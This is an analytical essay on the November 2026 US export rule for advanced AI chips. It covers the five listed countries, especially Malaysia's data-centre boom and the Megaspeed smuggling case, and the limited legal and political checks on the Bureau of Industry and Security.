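That exemption is a good test of equal treatment. Suppose a Japanese company and an American one build identical data centres in Johor. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both could have applied for the same worldwide authorisation. Under the November 2026 rule, the Japanese company's supplier needs a licence, while the American company's supplier sends reports. The companies do differ in a relevant way. If servers go missing at a subsidiary in Johor, American investigators and courts can make the managers of an American parent company explain far more easily than those of a foreign one.

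But this is a better reason for giving American companies an easier procedure than for denying one to everyone else. If a Japanese company agreed to file the same reports, open its books and let inspectors count its servers, BIS would need another reason to treat it as a greater risk. The AI Diffusion Rule offered foreign companies a similar bargain through its approved-operator scheme. Without an equivalent, it is hard to tell whether the American exemption is meant to prevent smuggling or to help American cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

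BIS can write more exact conditions. Its January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200-class chips for China lists what exporters must show, including whether the chip was already on sale in the United States. Meeting these conditions can get a sale approved but would not get China reclassified. The Brazilian government has no comparably exact published conditions for getting Brazil off the list.

### Would giving reasons expose sources?

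A duty to give reasons requires officials who restrict someone to state the ground for the restriction and explain how it applies, in enough detail for that person to respond. This helps the person correct a mistake or change the conduct that led to the restriction. It also makes officials write down a reason that others will read, which tends to be harder than having one in mind.

The usual defence of withholding reasons is that evidence of smuggling often comes from informants and other secret sources, whom a detailed explanation could expose. If BIS published evidence on four of the five countries and nothing on the fifth, it would reveal that it had a secret source there. That is a fair argument for describing all five at the same level of detail.

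Publishing exact thresholds could also help smugglers. If BIS revealed that it lists a country when its chip imports triple within a year, resellers would spread their orders over several countries to keep each country below the threshold.

There is also a diplomatic argument for giving vague reasons. If BIS suspects that a friendly government's officials are taking bribes, saying so publicly could end that government's cooperation. Citing only a general risk lets both sides deal with the matter quietly.

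These are good reasons to withhold evidence but much weaker reasons to withhold criteria, because a list of the factors that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers when classifying a country does not identify any informant. BIS published criteria for the AI Diffusion Rule, and nobody seems to have suggested that this endangered anyone. Some of the evidence is also public. In the same rule, BIS relied on "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and citing published reports is unlikely to compromise a source.

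BIS could meet most of the duty by publishing a short list of grounds and saying which apply to each country. The grounds might include resellers who don't check their customers, customs officers who don't inspect goods leaving the country, or a government that refuses to let American officials verify where the chips are. BIS could state these without giving dates, names or numbers, then give each government more detail in confidence, withholding anything that would identify a source. It may already have briefed the five governments privately, which would meet part of the duty. But a company in Bangkok that must now wait for a licence would still not know why, and outsiders could not compare the grounds for Thailand with those for its neighbours.

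How much explanation BIS owes a country should also depend on how heavily the classification burdens it. A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. If BIS approves nearly every honest buyer within a few weeks, a sentence or two about each country might be enough, but it owes the five countries considerably more if applications take a year or if it refuses most of them. Urgency can justify delaying the explanation, but not for long. BIS gave data centres 90 days to obtain their licences, and it could explain its list in the same time.

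In Brazil's case, BIS may need little secrecy about its reasons. The Pecém site is already public, so if that is BIS's concern, naming it would let Brazil offer inspections there or let BIS attach conditions to that project alone. If BIS is concerned about something else and doesn't say so, Brazilian officials could spend months negotiating over the wrong site.

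## What exclusion does to the states outside

American controls can harm outside countries in two ways. BIS can refuse or delay a licence, which leaves a hospital or data centre without chips it could have used. It can also decide without hearing a government, which then can't put its case, learn the grounds for the decision or plan for the next change. Brazilian officials who negotiated over the wrong site, for example, would lack information whether or not they were also short of chips.

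A country can suffer either harm without the other. If BIS approved every Malaysian application within a week, Malaysia would lose almost no chips, but its companies would still be borrowing to build data centres whose chip supply a foreign agency could stop overnight. If BIS heard Malaysia's case in full and then refused a shipment for a good reason, Malaysia would lose the chips but have little reason to complain about the procedure. The remedies also differ, since faster licences wouldn't make the next rule easier to foresee, and a hearing wouldn't help a university that can't afford the chips.

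### Malaysia's boom

Malaysia has a lot to lose, and its ministers have responded in public. Data centres accounted for RM1.25 billion, or 0.4 per cent, of the investment it approved in 2021, and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Companies may take years to spend that money, and some never will.

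American controls helped to cause this boom. Chinese companies that could no longer import advanced chips rented them in South-East Asia instead, which US rules allowed at the time. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Singapore's pause on new data centres between 2019 and 2022 also contributed, as did cheaper land in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait.

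Malaysia therefore gained from China's exclusion, and the November 2026 rule may reduce that gain. Malaysia's claim to keep this income is weaker than a hospital's claim to its chips, because the business existed largely to get around a control. But the operators broke no American rule by renting out computing power, so they have a fair claim to time to adjust.

### Lenders stopped before the rule appeared

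Investors pulled back before BIS published anything. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of November 10, during the Megaspeed scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia. One banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" as soon as the United States investigates your company. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington.

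The new licence requirement did not yet exist, so it can't have deprived these projects of any chips. The banks were reacting to a decision they could neither see nor influence. Consultation would not have removed all of this uncertainty, since lenders also hesitate while governments talk, and some of the alarm was about how much business YTL did with Megaspeed. But a published draft and a date would have given the banks something to plan around.

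After the rule came out, Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, and thought up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never materialise. He said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and had reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients. If those clients had not yet signed up, some of the lost capacity was speculative, and Malaysia would lose less than his estimate implies.

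In *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitmen pelabur ke Malaysia*, Hashim (2026) reports by contrast that the chip restrictions have not weakened investors' commitment to the country, including in data centres. Both accounts could be right for now, because a company that has already bought land and started building has strong reason to finish, even if its bank won't lend for the next site.

### Refusal and delay

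The rule took effect on November 19, so it is too early to know how often BIS will refuse. Delay alone can be expensive. If a data centre has borrowed money for 1,000 H100s and expects to rent each one out for $2 an hour, a wait of 90 days costs it:

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 ≈ $4.3 million

The company must keep paying interest during that time, and its chips lose value as newer ones reach the market. A hospital waiting for a few dozen chips would lose much less money, but it may have no other way to do the work.

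Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence if they exceed the limit of about 760 H100s. That many chips need roughly one megawatt, including servers and cooling, and half of Malaysia's capacity is 700 megawatts. Much of that probably runs ordinary websites or the recommendation software that BIS exempts, but even a small part would far exceed the limit. Nvidia had allowed its cloud partners to do up to 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers, so an operator could have followed Nvidia's policy and still need a licence now.

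### Enforcing someone else's rule

After BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said he would ask Washington to clarify it, particularly on licensing and services to third parties. He had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His deputy then told parliament that Malaysia would review shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Malaysian taxpayers will pay for this work, although the US government wrote the rule.

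On December 1, Johari asked parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that he wants to create records and check whether the chips later go elsewhere.

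The request is reasonable. BIS will now collect many of the names itself, because sellers must apply for licences or, if the buyer is American, file reports. Companies may object to sharing their order books, but a list of importers would not identify an informant.

Malaysia could also have gathered much of this information on its own. It requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but smugglers can evade this fairly easily if nobody recorded the chips coming in. Light regulation probably also helped attract the data centres, so Malaysia has had some benefit from not collecting the information.

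### What tolerating evasion could cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider several penalties:

- Import restrictions, which could hurt exporters that have never handled a chip. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has put Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion.
- New licence requirements for advanced chips. These would add little for Malaysia, which already has one, unless BIS removed the exemption for American companies.
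- A lower status in the US export control regime.
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved in the evasion.

Only the last of these is aimed at those who took part. The others would fall on a whole country, and BIS's summary does not define "tolerate". A government whose minister takes bribes from smugglers clearly tolerates evasion, and punishing it would be fair. But the word might also cover a government that inspects shipments and misses most of them because it has too few customs officers and no list of importers. That government would be punished for being poor or badly informed. A government that doesn't know which standard BIS will apply may also do more than the rule requires.

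The threat has a sensible purpose, because smuggling through Malaysia mainly endangers other countries and Malaysia might otherwise do little about it. On November 10, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared Speedmatrix, and by November 19 Malaysia was investigating the company. Outside pressure seems to have worked, but most of that pressure came from the scandal, before BIS published its list of penalties.

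### Pressure to fall into line

On November 24, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry went further than the listing and had data centres told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide services to them. Megaspeed had denied the allegations against it, and only days earlier Johari had refused to accuse anyone without documents. Malaysia may have received new evidence in the meantime. Even if it hadn't, ignoring the listing would have been risky because the whole country faced the threat of penalties.

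Anwar told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, but not a similar restriction on companies from other countries. He also said he would refuse any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. He had already put Malaysia's position to President Trump in Manila, and to the US secretary of state and trade representative, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

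The condition Anwar described does not appear in BIS's summary of the November rule, which mainly covers advanced chips going to Malaysia and how data centres use them. He may have been talking about separate trade negotiations, since he referred to existing agreements. In either case, his limits hardly conflict with the rule, because Malaysia could accept any number of Chinese chip factories and still meet all of BIS's requirements for its data centres.

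Prime Minister Anwar can raise the matter with the American president, which gives Malaysia some voice, and more than most small countries can expect. But he also said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its chip industry. Buchanan and Keohane's doubt about weak democracies applies here, because a state's agreement means little when it has so much to lose by refusing.

The number of jobs at risk is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that on December 6 Anwar sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact because tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was referring to the whole chip industry. Most of its workers in Malaysia package and test chips, many of which are far too weak for the rule to cover. The ministers had also not yet reported back. The figure is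 therefore a better guide to how many people have reason to worry than to how many will lose their jobs.

### Renting from American companies or buying from Chinese ones

The exemption for American companies may change who owns Malaysia's data centres. If Google and a Malaysian operator both want chips for Johor, a bank will prefer Google's project, because Google's supplier needs no licence. Over time, more Malaysian universities and companies would rent computing power from American firms, which already have large projects in the country, including Google's, worth US$15 billion.

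Renting chips suits many users. A university that needs 64 chips for part of the year can avoid buying servers and hiring people to run them. But the provider sets the price and can cut off a customer at once, whereas a chip the university owns keeps working after a dispute with the seller. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a wider dependence in which poorer countries adopt AI systems designed for conditions unlike their own. Chip controls did not create that dependence, but they could deepen it by favouring American owners.

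Excluded states could also buy chips from Chinese suppliers, at least in theory. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a project to install servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but withdrew her remarks within days. That month, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. BIS may therefore claim authority even over chips that a country buys from Huawei to avoid American controls.

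Supply was another obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Huawei can probably make more now, but Chinese developers still want its chips. Buyers would also have to pay to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and would then depend on Huawei instead. Huang's argument that controls push customers towards Chinese technology is plausible as a long-term prediction, but there is little evidence so far that countries are switching on a large scale. Anwar has kept that option open by refusing to shut out Chinese investors, but he has not used it.

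### Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Brazil's government wants to buy advanced chips itself. Its 2024 AI plan envisaged spending R$23 billion over several years and promised a public supercomputer among the world's five most powerful. In 2025 the government proposed tax relief for data centres under the Redata scheme. A Brazilian public laboratory has no American parent company, so its supplier now needs a licence, even if the supplier is American. *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), published in Jornal de Brasília on November 17, reported that the government was still assessing the impact.

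Delay is a particular problem for a public project, because a ministry that can't spend its money this year may not get it again next year. But a single government supercomputer is easy to inspect. BIS could promise a quick decision on it in return for regular visits, which would spare Brazil much of the harm at little risk.

Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed. On November 12, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. According to press reports, BIS staff faced limits on their own Megaspeed investigation in 2025. If so, BIS may have had little help to offer. Days after Singapore's complaint, BIS named the country as a high risk for diversion. Singapore is rich and has capable investigators, so a lack of money can't explain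 poor enforcement there, but the United States may share the blame for slow progress in this case.

Anwar hopes the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, will take a common position, which he thinks would strengthen their arguments. He has begun discussions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and said on December 6 that he might soon raise the matter with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto.

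Indonesia has a direct interest in the rule on data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Jakarta. The new rule would require a licence for an arrangement of that size unless an exemption applied. Thailand's investment board approved a TikTok data-hosting project worth about 127 billion baht in January 2025. BIS's exemption for recommendation software may cover part of TikTok's work there, but its supplier would still need a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand. The United States also listed at least one company in Thailand along with Megaspeed.

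It isn't clear whether Indonesia and Thailand would join Malaysia in a common position. The four countries share an interest in learning why BIS listed them and in getting licences faster. But they also compete for data centres, and the first to satisfy BIS might draw projects away from the other three.

### Where the computing capacity is

The harm to these five countries is part of a much larger inequality. No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers use partial counts. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu checked where large cloud companies offered AI chips for rent. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for individual clusters and estimated their computing power. Okolo and Raji cite a count of all kinds of data centres.

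| Source | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu | Just over 30 countries had such sites; American and Chinese companies ran more than nine in ten | Counts sites and not chips; leaves out private clusters and many local providers |
| Pilz and colleagues | About 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China | Covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total; some owners are secretive |
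| Okolo and Raji | Almost half of all data centres were in the United States | Includes data centres with no AI chips |

The first two counts date from early 2025, and companies have built a lot more capacity since. The 75 per cent figure is also imprecise, because Chinese owners have good reason to hide clusters that contain smuggled chips. But the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most countries have very little AI computing power of their own.

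Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also distinguish three questions that people often confuse: where a data centre is, who owns it and who made its chips. Malaysia has done well at attracting data centres. A Google data centre in Johor full of Nvidia chips counts as Malaysian capacity by location, although American companies own the building and designed the chips.

### How much of the gap comes from controls

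American licensing can't have caused most of the gap, because most countries have never needed a licence. Even Brazil and Malaysia didn't need one until November 2026, so their position in early 2025 had other causes. At most, fear of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule may have put off some investors for a few months.

No country has ever reached a cap, and few would have come near the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $1.5 billion, excluding the building, and need about 70 megawatts of electricity. The cap might well have restricted Malaysia, where 70 megawatts is only 5 per cent of data-centre capacity. But it would have made no practical difference for years to the many countries where the large cloud companies offered no AI chips.

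Okolo and Raji point to more basic obstacles. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. Many universities in poorer countries lack the computers, up-to-date courses and specialists to teach advanced AI, and skilled researchers often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Training a leading model cost millions of dollars and was on course to cost $1 billion by 2027, which most research institutions in rich countries cannot afford either. A data centre also needs reliable electricity and customers who can pay.

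Assigning a percentage of the gap to each cause would be misleading, though, because a data centre needs money, electricity, skilled staff, customers and permission to buy its chips, and lacking any one of them is enough to stop it. A licence can therefore determine whether a project goes ahead only where a country already has the other four.

The November rule affects countries of the second kind. Okolo and Raji name seven cities that earlier research identified as emerging AI hubs: Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangkok, Jakarta and Lagos. Four of them are in countries that BIS has listed. The controls therefore account for little of today's global gap, but they could seriously harm some of the countries with the best chance of narrowing it. Others may benefit, since a company that gives up on Johor could build in Bangalore instead.

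Even in Malaysia, the rule can't explain everything. Malaysia approved RM27.7 billion of investment in the third quarter of 2026, down from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half, if the two figures cover the same kinds of project. One large project can distort a quarter, but the drop came before the scandal and the rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes an industry that already faced questions over financing and returns. Electricity may be a tighter limit than chips. Johari has put the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at 23.5 gigawatts, almost 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity the industry reports. Malaysia was unlikely to build all of that even without the rule.

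The danger BIS cites is also real. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that 400 had arrived. The estimate is very uncertain and the prosecution involved far fewer chips, but together they make it hard to dismiss diversion through South-East Asia as an excuse for protecting American business.

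They do not justify every burden the rule imposes. Renting chips in Johor to a Chinese company was legal and left the chips in place, while a smuggler there broke the law by moving chips elsewhere. Investors now treat both as part of Malaysia's China risk, so the smuggling may make it harder for an honest operator to borrow. Malaysia could help by recording imports, and BIS by sharing the importers' names. Neither step would require BIS to allow more chips into China.

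## Checks inside the United States on chip export decisions

Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Washington for the importers' names because American law gives him no right to them. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licensing information confidential unless officials decide that releasing it is in the national interest, so BIS may share the names but doesn't have to.

Several American institutions can question or reverse what BIS does. The agency takes public comments on many of its rules, courts hear a narrow range of lawsuits, companies can appeal license refusals, and Congress can summon officials and change the law. Foreigners can use some of these checks themselves, but for the others they need an American with the same complaint.

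### Comments on a rule already in force

An agency issues an interim final rule without first proposing it for public comment. The rule takes effect before the agency reads the comments, and the agency may amend it afterwards. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, most agencies need a good reason to skip the proposal. BIS doesn't, because Congress exempted export controls from that requirement.

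Comments on the November 2026 rule close on January 19, 2027. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence by February 17. If BIS agreed with a comment that arrived on the last day, it would have only 29 days to change the rule before the operator had to comply. A prudent operator will apply for the licence as well as comment.

Anyone may comment, including a foreign government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets companies file a confidential version alongside a public one, which helps a data centre operator in Johor that can't explain its losses without naming its customers. Morrison Foerster lists the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding linked data centres together as key issues to raise. Comments on these issues are promising because operators know more than BIS does about how their networks behave, and earlier complaints about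 technical definitions led to TPP. A comment from Brazil on why BIS listed the country is less promising, since Brazilian officials would have to guess which accusation to answer.

Malaysia's ministers have so far responded in parliament and in direct talks with American officials. South Korea's experience suggests they may be right to prefer talks. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed that chipmakers who took American subsidies could expand their advanced factories in China by no more than 5 per cent over ten years. The South Korean government filed a public comment asking it to reconsider its definition of an expansion, but the final rule kept the 5 per cent limit. That rule concerned subsidies, and Seoul had the advantage of commenting before it took effect.

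South Korea got more from private talks about export controls. In October 2022, Washington allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories for a year, and a year later it made the permission open-ended. But in August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this permission, and the companies then had to settle for yearly approvals. A concession won in private talks can also be withdrawn in private, and the government that won it has no published criteria to appeal to.

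Comments can't fully explain why BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, because it did so two days before the comment period closed.

The president can also make the comment process seem pointless by contradicting the rule. On November 20, a day after the new rule took effect, Trump said the United States was not allowing data centres to go into other countries and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them there. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. The rule allows data centres abroad, subject to licences. A Thai company preparing a comment on the rule can't know whether it still reflects the president's policy.

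Some companies don't have to wait for a comment period to influence export rules. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions in Congress on December 2. The next day, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026), Senator Andy Kim said Teter had testified that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is one senator's summary of the testimony. If it is accurate, companies from the country that the controls target read drafts that Malaysia and Brazil had no chance to see. It would also weaken the argument that consulting other governments would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips, since those buyers would have had the warning anyway.

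### What a court will hear

When most federal agencies make a decision, the people it harms can ask a judge to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. A Brazilian company can't challenge the five-country list this way, because section 4821 of title 50 of the United States Code exempts what BIS does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review and rulemaking.

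A 2021 court case involving the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi shows how much difference the exemption makes. The Defense Department had put Xiaomi on a list of alleged Chinese military companies under another law, which has no such exemption. Its evidence included the company's investments in 5G and AI and an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese state. A federal judge in Washington found the evidence too weak and suspended the designation in March, and the department agreed to drop it in May.

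A company can still bring two kinds of claim against BIS, both hard to win: that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution.

In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged its place on the Entity List. BIS had listed the mill in July 2020 over forced labour, which its owner, a Hong Kong shirt maker, denied. The mill argued that Congress had not authorised listings on human-rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because export control decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review, the mill had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its authority, and a debatable reading of the statute was not enough. The law lets Commerce restrict foreign parties that threaten American national security or foreign policy, and the judges thought foreign policy could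 include human rights.

A challenge to the five-country list would probably fail for the same reason. Preventing diversion to China is well within any reading of national security, and the exemption keeps courts from deciding questions such as whether Thailand is riskier than its neighbours. A stronger case would need to show that BIS had broken a clear prohibition. For example, the Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application, so an applicant billed for one could point to a specific violation.

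Constitutional claims help outsiders even less. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and in 2002 the same appeals court held that a foreign state is not a "person" whom the guarantee protects. An American exporter could bring a due process claim, but only about its own treatment.

The exemption has a serious justification. If a judge suspends a control for six months and then upholds it, chips exported in the meantime won't come back. Judges also know less than officials about smuggling networks, and a lawsuit can expose an informant. But American courts already review Treasury sanctions under the Administrative Procedure Act, and judges in those cases can read classified evidence in private. The need for secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why companies can have a court review the reasons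 for Treasury sanctions but not the reasons for an Entity List designation. The risk of irreversible shipments is a better reason, but it supports keeping controls in force during a lawsuit more than refusing to hear one.

### Appeals within BIS

A company that can't go to court can still ask BIS to think again. If BIS intends to refuse the Taiwanese server maker's application to ship H100s to Kuala Lumpur, the procedure is:

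1. BIS tells the company that it intends to refuse and gives its reasons, as far as it thinks security allows.
2. The company has 20 days to reply.
3. If BIS still refuses, the company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the agency.
4. The under secretary's decision is final.

This gives an applicant more explanation than the Malaysian government has received about the whole country. It is a weak review, because the head of the agency that refused the application makes the final decision.

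The appeal also covers only decisions about particular parties. The server maker can argue that its Malaysian customer is honest, but not that Malaysia should come off the list, because nobody can appeal a regulation. Malaysia's government could appeal if BIS refused chips for a government project, such as a public supercomputer. Otherwise, it can only ask BIS to amend the rule.

Under a separate procedure, companies on the Entity List can petition the interagency committee to remove them, but they cannot appeal if it refuses. One company that was removed is Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment. BIS listed it in February 2024 because its products had helped the Egyptian government censor the internet and monitor dissidents. Sandvine changed its management and began to withdraw from dozens of undemocratic countries, and BIS removed it that October.

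Sandvine knew what BIS objected to and could change its conduct. A petition helps a company much less if BIS has mistaken it for someone else, or if it can't work out what it is accused of. Companies also can't easily judge their chances of removal, because BIS publishes removals in the Federal Register but not the petitions it rejects.

### Congress

Congress is the only one of these bodies that can overrule BIS on policy, and it is moving to do so. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026. The same month, the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud access under export controls. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

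On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of a joint defence bill that includes three chip measures. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, though they had not by December 9.

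| Measure | What it would do | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Adds a possible refusal for licences that it covers |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips sent abroad | Foreign buyers would own chips that American officials could trace |
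| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Allies would have 150 days to align their controls |

The 30-day period and the 150-day deadline come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The 30-day period would let Congress stop a licence that BIS had decided to grant. The bill gives Congress no power to grant a licence that BIS had refused, so applicants would gain no new way to appeal.

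The defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, as the November rule already does. BIS can amend its own rule if a Malaysian operator persuades it in a comment that the threshold is too low, but it can't amend a statute. Depending on the bill's wording, Congress may settle in December some of the questions that BIS is taking comments on until January.

The Chip Security Act could help honest buyers. A Johor operator that could prove all its servers were still in the building would have a much better case for a quick licence. But the technology used to prove this would also give American officials a lot of information about the operator's business, and the buyers who would have to accept it have no vote on how much it may report.

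### The Megaspeed inquiry

Congress can also make officials explain themselves, but the Megaspeed case shows how much that depends on who is asking. The senior Democrats on two House committees asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for records by December 1, including any contact between Nvidia and the investigators. Because they are in the minority, they can't force him to comply. The Senate Banking Committee, which Republicans control, voted on December 3 to let its chairman subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear on December 17. Nobody audibly objected, although Lutnick serves in a Republican president's cabinet.

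The inquiry has already produced information that Singapore and Malaysia could use. The Justice and Commerce Departments now say that Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The same month, BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore, before the Justice Department took over the criminal case. This timeline, reported by EconoTimes, suggests that American and Singaporean investigators cooperated at least for a while, despite Singapore's later complaint about limited help. A federal indictment also alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

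Singapore's ministers can read the testimony but can't ask questions. Senators are likely to ask Lutnick why Commerce was slow to act against a suspected smuggler. The senators have less reason to ask why Commerce listed Singapore days after Singapore complained, or what it told Singapore's investigators in 2025. Grant and Keohane would recognise this as accountability by delegation. It may work very well for the Americans who gave Lutnick his power, even if nobody asks the question that matters most to Singapore.

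### Auditors

The GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can both audit BIS. In December 2024 the GAO published a review of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. It examined the trouble companies had complying with them and found that BIS had taken steps to help.

Neither auditor can overturn a licence decision or a listing, but their staff with security clearances can read files that BIS would never show a foreign government. The GAO could check whether the evidence against Thailand is as strong as the evidence against Malaysia, and publish its conclusion without revealing the evidence. But Congress sets most of the GAO's work, so a Thai minister who wanted this review would have to find a committee willing to request it.

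### Which way the pressure runs

Most pressure from Congress is for tighter controls. When BIS released the November rule, the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, praised it for closing loopholes. His statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) mentions none of the five countries the rule lists. A group of senators had written to Commerce on November 12 asking for action on remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Democrats are just as strict. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three measures in the defence bill and wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag showing which country it goes to.

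Members of Congress who vote for a control that proves too strict will rarely hear from the people it hurts, but those who vote against a control may have to explain their vote to constituents if chips are smuggled. This pressure to support controls isn't simply prejudice against foreigners. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Legislators would be failing in their job if they ignored the smuggling.

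Nor does the pressure always succeed. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. A year later, Nvidia faced three bills and a scandal, and Huang seemed to favour the legislation.

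Foreign interests also won a concession in this year's bill. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one allows this with American permission. Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, says the act is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy now. China had much less success. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that it objected in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill.

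The governments and companies that have gotten the United States to loosen its controls have usually had something Washington needed, or an American ally who would profit from the change. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory that American chip designers depend on. Nvidia wanted to sell H200s to China, which benefited when Washington allowed the sales.

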